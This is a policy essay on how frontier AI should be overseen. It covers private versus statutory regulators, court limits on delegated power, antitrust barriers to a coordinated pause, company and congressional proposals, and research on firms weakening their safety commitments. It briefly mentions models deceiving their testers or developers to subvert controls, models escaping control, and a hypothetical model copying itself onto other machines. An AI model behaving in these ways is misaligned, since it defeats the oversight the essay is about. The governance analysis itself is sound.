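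Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license testing companies and the date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. A group of experts would then judge whether each license applicant's methods justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make certain toxins. At first they would decide case by case what counts as high confidence, then add more precise measures as they learned.

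Thomas objects that the experts could not tell whether a testing company's results were valid without running tests of their own, so two sets of people would do the same work. This is a serious problem for rare disasters. Accident rates eventually show whether a regulator of self-driving cars is any good. A regulator of biological risk may have a clean record because it is thorough, or because nobody has yet tried an attack with the models it approved. Thomas would either have one body perform the audits or keep outside auditors and give them rules about procedure, since compliance with those is easier to check.

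The market is also very small. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not support competing regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and some fear of losing them. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen frontier companies. If four regulators divided them evenly, each would have three clients and could lose a third of its income by angering one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licenses of regulators that give in to such pressure. They acknowledge that it might not, citing the Federal Aviation Administration's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Still, a government with four licensed regulators can close one and send its clients to the other three, whereas a government that closed its only testing body would have to stop the testing or do it itself.

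California's SB 813, which was still pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, is a milder version. A state commission would set standards for independent verification organizations and license them, and AI companies that passed their checks would gain some protection from lawsuits. Thomas thinks the bill fails on competition, since a careless company could stay out. He also complains that it gives AI companies no direct role in setting standards, which many people would count in its favor. An essay in The Dispatch objects to using lawsuits as the incentive, because such schemes reduce the courts to a threat that pushes developers towards private regulators. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* points out that insurers, another possible source of private discipline, cannot price AI risk until government sets clear standards of liability.

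### How much supervision the courts require

In the United States, a private body may help the government regulate, but it may not make the final decision. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine, and its main cases are about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large producers and miners' representatives agree on hours and wages that would bind every other producer. The Court objected to giving companies power over their own competitors. Congress then passed a new law, which the Court upheld in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Under this law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The producers still did much of the work, but they functioned "subordinately" to the commission.

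Horseracing is a current test of the limits of supervised self-regulation. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2022 that this limited oversight was unconstitutional. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and all three appeals courts that have considered the amended version have accepted it.

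The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit in June that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's consent, and that later review of a fine did not make the Authority subordinate. He compared it to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull drivers over and ticket them, with the police checking the fines later. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton had earlier held for the Sixth Circuit that the Authority yields to the FTC and lacks the final say on both rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).

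FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reported in July that the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so the Authority was still operating in most of the country. The states that had lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, the Authority planned to seek review of its own defeat, and the Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again. The Supreme Court's most recent guidance, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), helps only a little. The Court allowed a private company to calculate telephone companies' contributions to a public fund, but that company was "just doing arithmetic", and the government had to approve the result before it took effect.

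FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure, but an appeals court held in 2024 that it probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules. In April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Joseph Hoefer's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

The table compares Thomas's design with the two existing bodies. Its description of their supervision follows Duncan's, except for FINRA's change after the Alpine case.

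| Can the agency ... | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horseracing Authority | Thomas's agency over an AI body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rewrite the body's rules? | Yes | Yes, since the amendment | Yes, on subjects that the statute lists |
| investigate and punish companies itself? | Yes | No | Yes |
| review a penalty before it takes effect? | Yes, for an expulsion | Only by granting a stay | Not specified |
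| remove the body's directors? | Yes, for cause | No | No, but it can veto new ones |
| withdraw the body's authority? | Yes | No | Not specified, but it can punish the body |

Thomas's agency would have some of the powers the Fifth Circuit found lacking in the horseracing case, most importantly the power to bring cases itself. But he does not say that it could withdraw the private body's authority, and he deliberately denies it the power to remove directors so that a president cannot use the agency against them. The court did not call either power indispensable, and the agency's other powers may be enough. Still, protecting the board from the president, Thomas's newest reason for having a private body, makes that body easier to challenge in court. The protection is also weaker than it looks, because a president who can fire the agency's head can have the agency rewrite the rules, whoever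 sits on the board. Thomas would limit this by requiring public comment, stated reasons and judicial review, but those safeguards could protect a public regulator's rules just as well.

The *Alpine* case matters most for releases. A company that failed the body's tests could not deploy its model, so a private decision might keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the body has too much power without close supervision, but that close supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays a private body was supposed to avoid. Cato is right about blocked releases, where the agency should probably confirm the decision first. But this does not slow the body's other work. Cato itself would let technical standards change continuously and save the elaborate procedures for decisions that exclude a company. If the statute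 gave the agency two weeks to confirm or lift a block, the body could keep much of its speed, provided the agency had people able to judge the tests.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes a more sweeping objection for the Washington Legal Foundation. The Constitution requires officials who exercise real executive power to be appointed in certain ways, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's officials enforce federal law but were not appointed in any of these ways, so Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that any copy for AI would be too. The Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing Authority's enforcement powers but rejected a similar argument about appointments because it considered the Authority a private body. Thomas would have to be careful that his proposed body also counts as private, since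 he suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. If the government kept a permanent right to appoint most of the board, the courts would probably treat the body as part of the government.

### Antitrust limits on joint safety rules

Until there is a statute, the companies also have to worry about antitrust law, which Gavoor calls the central limit on private governance. If three rivals agree not to release a certain kind of model, they are restricting supply, whatever their motives. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that courts usually treat boycotts, including joint refusals to make certain products, as illegal per se, meaning they do not ask whether the agreement did any good. Courts may judge some professional standards, such as those of engineers, under a more lenient test called the rule of reason, which weighs the effects, but only benefits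 to competition count. If a company defended a joint delay by saying it made a disaster less likely, the court might not be able to consider that benefit.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed rulebook that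 forbids members to release a model would be much stronger evidence, so the suit gives companies a reason to keep their joint rules vague.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A Mercatus Center paper argues that joint work on standards and safety tests should ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason, with safe harbors where appropriate. It cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already limits damages for joint ventures that notify the government. The planned Standards Authority could therefore publish a shared hacking test fairly safely. It would be riskier to expel a member for releasing a model that failed the test, or for the other members to promise to hold back similar models.

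Thomas sees this as a reason to legislate, since Congress can let competitors coordinate under supervision, as it has with FINRA's more than 3,000 members. It also limits what we can learn from the voluntary stage, because a body that is afraid to punish its members can't show whether it would punish them without that fear.

### Who holds the private regulator to account?

Several libertarians object that a body like FINRA uses the government's power without the government's duties. Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, who supports such a body for AI, quotes an earlier *Washington Examiner* article that called these organizations an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Voters cannot remove the organizations' directors, and a company cannot leave one without closing its business.

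Duncan describes how the horseracing Authority punished a veterinarian who had bought a substance before the Authority banned it and forgot two buckets of it in a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban took effect. The Authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and barred them from practice for fourteen months, an administrative judge agreed, and the FTC declined to hear the case. A public agency could be just as harsh, but the veterinarian's members of Congress could have called its head to a hearing and cut its budget. Both are harder to do with a private body that collects its own fees.

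Large companies complain too. In April 2026 a court found the Authority's old formula for charging racetracks "arbitrary and capricious", in a suit by Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby. The court also held the formula to the standards of the Administrative Procedure Act, FBT Gibbons reports, so a private body may still face the procedures that slow agencies down. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September the company asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. Racetrack owners can hire lawyers and appeal to federal agencies, and AI companies could do the same, but the public that an AI body is supposed to protect would have to rely on the independent governors and the periods for public comment.

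The Cato Institute would divide testing among several private bodies. One might test for hacking under the cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks under the health department, while CAISI set a minimum standard for all of them. Only public agencies could compel disclosure, impose penalties or block a release. This would avoid much of the constitutional trouble, and no single body would become irreplaceable. It might handle deception badly, since no agency specializes in models that deceive their testers, though all of them would face the problem. Cato also expects a single body to lose its independence gradually as the government takes over its decisions, as it thinks happened in securities regulation. If that is right, even an arrangement meant to last would slowly hand oversight to the government without anyone having planned it.

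Hoefer would keep the single body but have any compulsory scheme expire after five years, so that it has to show results and lawmakers have to vote on renewing it. That vote would mean little if companies needed a certificate for every release and only that body could issue one, because Congress would renew the scheme rather than stop all releases or drop the tests. To give lawmakers a real choice, the statute would need to let the agency issue certificates itself after the five years, and fund the necessary staff from the first year.

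## The case for a statutory regulator from the start

Supporters of a statutory regulator want Congress to create it now, with public testers hired first and either no industry body or private testers working under the regulator's license. Their main reason is that only a government can force a company to open its records or stop it from releasing a model it is determined to release. They also worry that a working industry body would make a regulator look unnecessary, and that legislators who let the companies oversee themselves first would never take over.

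The argument about enforcement is hard to answer. A private body can expel a company that refuses to hand over a model, but the company can go on selling it. A regulator can fine the company for refusing and ask a court to enforce its order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September with groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The groups complained that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped their control. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and they wanted mandatory, independent audits that also cover models companies use only internally.

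The worry that legislators will lose interest is plausible but harder to prove. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, argues that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves for a decade and still has not fixed the results. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the theory less well. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, but that same morning Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Senate talks on AI safety had already stalled, so the accord cannot have been the cause. Two months later, members of Congress published the toughest AI bills so far. The companies' promises evidently did not stop these members from writing bills, though they may still make other members less willing to vote for one.

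### Amodei's aviation agency and Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework together with Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, they propose a testing regime in which the government could block a deployment that fails the tests or reverse one that has already happened. Amodei would give the agency in charge this power immediately. His model for it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve a new airliner design before the plane can carry passengers.

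By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

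This threshold is so high that the government could not block a model that could help criminals shut down a regional payment system, if the likely result was $400 million in losses and no deaths. The list apparently omits chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, however many people the model endangered. Anthropic has an interest in a clear limit, since the June export controls on its models contained no such threshold. But a spokesperson said that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework, so the power to block from the first day was perhaps always meant for emergencies.

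Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so a slow assessment would delay the warning.

Of the four powers, Anthropic's draft would immediately give the government the power to stop a release, but leave much of the testing in private hands. The FAA analogy may be closer than Amodei intends, since the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The power to block a release does little good if the people who would raise the alarm depend on the company for their next contract. Anthropic's rule on payment helps, but an evaluator can still lose a client over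 unfavorable findings, even if no contract says so.

### OpenAI's plan to build up CAISI

OpenAI also holds that democratic governments should make the rules, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out eight days before Anthropic's framework. It would give the government a larger role in testing and no power to stop a release. The plan has two main steps:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it. CAISI gets access to classified computers and can hire quickly at competitive pay, and its director reports to a Cabinet-level official.
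2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models must go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI can recommend safeguards. The company decides whether to release, and publishes the findings and its response to them.

Private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine the largest developers periodically. Their priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

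OpenAI's argument for going in steps is sensible. An agency with a tiny budget and no permanent director would fail if Congress gave it every duty at once, and the failure would discredit the whole idea. But OpenAI does not say who decides when CAISI is ready, so its second step has the same vague trigger as Hassabis's move to mandatory tests.

The fallback rule is the bigger weakness. If CAISI misses its deadline for an evaluation, perhaps because it lacks staff or computers, the company may release the model without penalty. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and CAISI can complete twelve evaluations a year. Eighteen of the thirty models could then be lawfully released without an evaluation, and an administration that disliked testing could limit it just by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise notes that the requirement is only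 as strong as CAISI's capacity.

OpenAI is right to fear the opposite rule, under which an understaffed agency could hold up every release in the country. A compromise would let CAISI extend the deadline once, by a fixed number of days, if it published its reasons. The lack of any blocking power is harder to defend, particularly since Sam Altman has proposed firmer oversight internationally. According to Axios, he wants a US-led forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A government that cannot keep uncertified models off its own market would have trouble persuading other governments to keep them off theirs.

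OpenAI would also have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that there could be a period with no working state or federal law, because Congress can displace state laws with one vote but the federal tests, definitions and certified assessors will take years to build. As an example of such delay, it cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raised a similar concern about the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June. He thought it the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws.

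### Three bills in Congress

Proposals for compulsory federal oversight predate the summer's incidents. OpenAI itself advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

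More proposals followed in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

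By early December, three more developed bills had been proposed. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
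| What a model needs before release | To meet safety standards that the government sets | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who can block | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a House Republican | Senator Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

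The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from industry oversight. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before it went on sale, which would catch some dangers that a review thirty days before release misses. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

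Companies that agreed among themselves to develop models more slowly would risk an antitrust suit. A statutory regulator could impose the same limit on every company, including any that had refused to agree. For people who think the pace of development is itself dangerous, this is probably the best reason to want a regulator.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, which gives the government the most control over releases. But private organizations would test the models, and officials would rely largely on those results when approving or refusing them. The protection a license provided would therefore depend on how closely the government supervised the testing organizations.

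Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill with uniform national standards, which its sponsors wanted so that rules would not differ from state to state. The revised FRONTIER Act keeps stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

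The July version based its requirements on company size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, every frontier developer would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have needed an outside check that they followed their own safety frameworks. Only very large ones would have needed a licensed organization to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. These two checks resemble the two stages of audit in Google's plan, but the July bill would have applied both from the start.

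The FRONTIER Act also defined a critical safety incident, which OpenAI's blueprint leaves undefined. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Deception would count only if it occurred outside a deliberate test and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies would still argue about what "materially" means, but they would have a statutory definition to work from instead of waiting years for one.

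None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. They had published an outline two weeks earlier and were still asking experts for comments. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. The current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, so any bill not passed within weeks will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature, and he has opposed federal legislation.

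Hashim and colleagues mention no sunset clause in any of the three. That fits the sponsors' aim of a permanent regulator, though a regulator that performs badly can become as hard to remove as an industry body.

### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

OpenAI would build the public authority around CAISI, and the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI new powers over companies. In Britain, by contrast, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The committee's report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, makes this recommendation and sets out ten gaps in AI safety and security.

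There is a good case for separating testing from enforcement while companies still choose what to share. An engineer who has found something strange in a new model may talk about it freely with a visiting scientist, but may call a lawyer first if the scientist can fine the company. Testers who also enforce the rules may be reluctant to admit that their tests missed something, because the admission would undermine past penalties.

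But separation costs more, because the regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand the institute's findings, and those experts are already scarce. The regulator would also need a right to see the findings, or the institute might learn of a danger and not report it, to protect its relationship with the company. Britain can more easily afford two bodies because its institute is much better funded than CAISI. Two departments with separate heads in a single body may be the most CAISI can manage until Congress provides more money.

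### Slow laws, scarce staff and political control

Google objects to a government agency mainly because it believes one would be too slow. Supporters reply that a statute can fix the regulator's powers and leave it the technical details, which it can revise without a new vote. They can also point out that the FRONTIER Act moved quickly at first, going from first discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But four months later the bill had a new text, which one of its two leaders had not signed on to, and neither house had passed it. The better reply is that the government is slow mainly when it lacks authority. The June export controls stopped Anthropic's models at once, but releasing them took longer because there was no procedure for it, which a statute could supply.

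The shortage of staff is a more serious objection. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to Bullock. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million for a good engineer, that would pay for at most a hundred people, with nothing left for computers. This comes to about twenty evaluators for each of the five or so leading developers. That may be enough to embed a team in each company, as the SAFE AI Act requires, but probably not to check everything the company does. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few companies, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors that doesn't exist yet.

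Americans for Responsible Innovation go further and would reverse the usual order. The government would do the checking first, because there is not yet a working market for private assurance (independent checks that a company is safe and follows the rules). If a healthy market develops, the government could gradually pass the work to private firms it approves, while keeping the power to act when they fail. Officials would learn what a good test looks like from experience before they had to judge someone else's. This plan also needs a trigger, since people could argue for years about whether the market is healthy. If nobody ever decided, the work would stay with the public authority.

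The hardest objection concerns political control, because all three regulators would sit in the Commerce Department under heads whom the president could fire at will. The July FRONTIER Act had even less protection. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the new Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation, though the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The omission seems to be left over from an earlier draft, in which the Secretary appointed CAISI's director. Congress could easily require confirmation, but the president could still fire the under secretary afterwards.

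How much this matters depends on what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a company needs approval to release a model, so an administration could delay approval until the company did it an unrelated favor. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to act to stop a release and show that the risk passes the threshold, and a court can compare its evidence with the statute. That protects companies better from political pressure but protects the public less, because a model can go on sale while officials are still working out what it can do.

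The administration already intervenes without an AI statute, though, so rejecting a regulator would not keep politics out of oversight. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a formal version of the administration's current approach. A law with stated grounds, deadlines and a right of appeal would give a president less room for favoritism than the improvised methods used in June. Axios reports a separate fear that certification will favor the biggest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through it. Assigning duties by developer size, as the July FRONTIER Act did, would address much of that concern.

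### The first eighteen months under the SAFE AI Act

Even the SAFE AI Act would leave companies in charge for a while. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after eighteen months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, almost a year after the date by which Hassabis fears dangerous open-source models could appear.

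Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI must hire evaluators before it can place them in companies. The July FRONTIER Act would have involved a similar delay. Its Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing the verification organizations, which could have applied for licenses only after that.

Existing state laws would cover part of the gap, because the SAFE AI Act leaves them in force. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). For the rest, the country would mostly depend on the White House accord and whatever standards body the companies had set up by then. People who want a statutory regulator from the start would therefore still rely on interim industry oversight, though the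 law would already set a date for it to end.

Emergency powers fill only part of the gap. Jacobs says they are for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", which would not obviously cover a model whose abilities are growing steadily more worrying. The Secretary also has to know about the danger. Suppose that in September 2027 a company's engineers find that a model they use internally has been copying itself onto other machines. If the duty to report incidents has not yet taken effect and no government evaluator works on site, the Secretary may first learn of it from the press. The accord's auditors would not help, since they report to the company's board.

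An order is also useless if the company cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill from July, would address this by requiring developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department would give the orders after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If both bills passed, two departments could order emergency action against the same model, so Congress would have to decide which one leads.

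The sponsors could shorten the gap by separating the duties that need a large staff from those that do not. From the day the law takes effect, companies can report incidents, maintain a way to shut down their models and give CAISI access on request, even if CAISI can use that access only a few times a year. Binding standards and resident evaluators could follow as CAISI hires. The bill should also state what happens if the standards are not ready after eighteen months. For example, it could make each company's published safety framework legally binding until the standards are ready, with fines for breaking it and no right to weaken it.

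## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments while law is awaited

Every plan described so far includes a period in which the public has to rely on companies' promises. Even under the SAFE AI Act, that period would last about eighteen months. People who accept such a period expect companies to keep their promises until a law is in place, because a company that skipped a test it had publicly promised would lose the trust of customers, staff and officials. Critics expect companies to keep their promises while doing so is easy and rewrite them once it becomes difficult. Both sides can agree that companies will keep easy promises, so the useful evidence is about promises that cost a lot of money or delay a release.

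### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, have outsiders test them, work toward sharing information about risks with governments, protect their model weights from theft and publish a report on each major release. The White House, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

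The promises would therefore end when law arrived, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a particular law covered enough of the same issues. There was also no rule for what would happen if Congress never acted, so the promises would last for as long as the companies still intended to keep them. More than three years later Congress has not acted, though the European Union and a few US states have made some similar duties binding.

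Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which would probably have exempted most of what the newcomers were building. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Soon after the July announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find that its model helped people make weapons, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

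At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds for the risks it considered intolerable. According to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies change their approach later if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

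Publishing a framework was probably the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep, and it had a clear deadline. Four more companies joined, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of the twenty in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as having published a framework. Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu were among those that had not, while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight missing frameworks, including those of all three Chinese signatories. So two in five companies failed to keep even an easy promise, though all the leading American developers kept it.

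### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their coauthors. Companies scored 53% on average.

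| Signed | Companies | Indicators met | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Inflection | 83%, 80%, 77%, 73%, 67%, 67%, 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | Between 37% and 53% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13% | 13% |

The results by topic partly support the critics. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But companies never promised to publish their security measures, and some have good reasons not to, so a zero may mean only that a company did not disclose them. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which secrecy cannot explain, because such rewards work only if people know about them. The highest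 average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that made no such models got full marks. The average among those that did was 84%.

Of the sixteen companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to their models. A public authority preparing to take over oversight will learn little about overseeing the other fourteen companies if it sees only these two companies' models.

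The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments. Some of the promises were also too vague to score strictly. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

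### Revisions to the safety frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it, and the Seoul frameworks were open to interpretation even before any changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, so an outsider could hardly ever show that they had broken their word.

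Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed substantively, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a list of nonbinding recommendations. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, such as by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The revised threshold compares the pace only with "historical rates". This makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

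The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that the same revisions added. If these are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also counts a minor loosening the same as the loss of a major safeguard, and a company can loosen its framework without doing any less testing. Claude models did much of the coding and no human other than Zhu checked it, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentage.

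Zhu also found that for 64% of the changes, the company's own account of the revision did not clearly identify what had changed. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than weakening one. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, although it had promised in Seoul to explain such changes. A regulator who later copied the current frameworks into law would adopt the weakened versions, possibly without knowing that stronger ones had existed.

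### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The best-known revision is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models reached higher levels of ability, and Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm until it had those safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some harder ones, such as protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

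Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since the think tank RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead.

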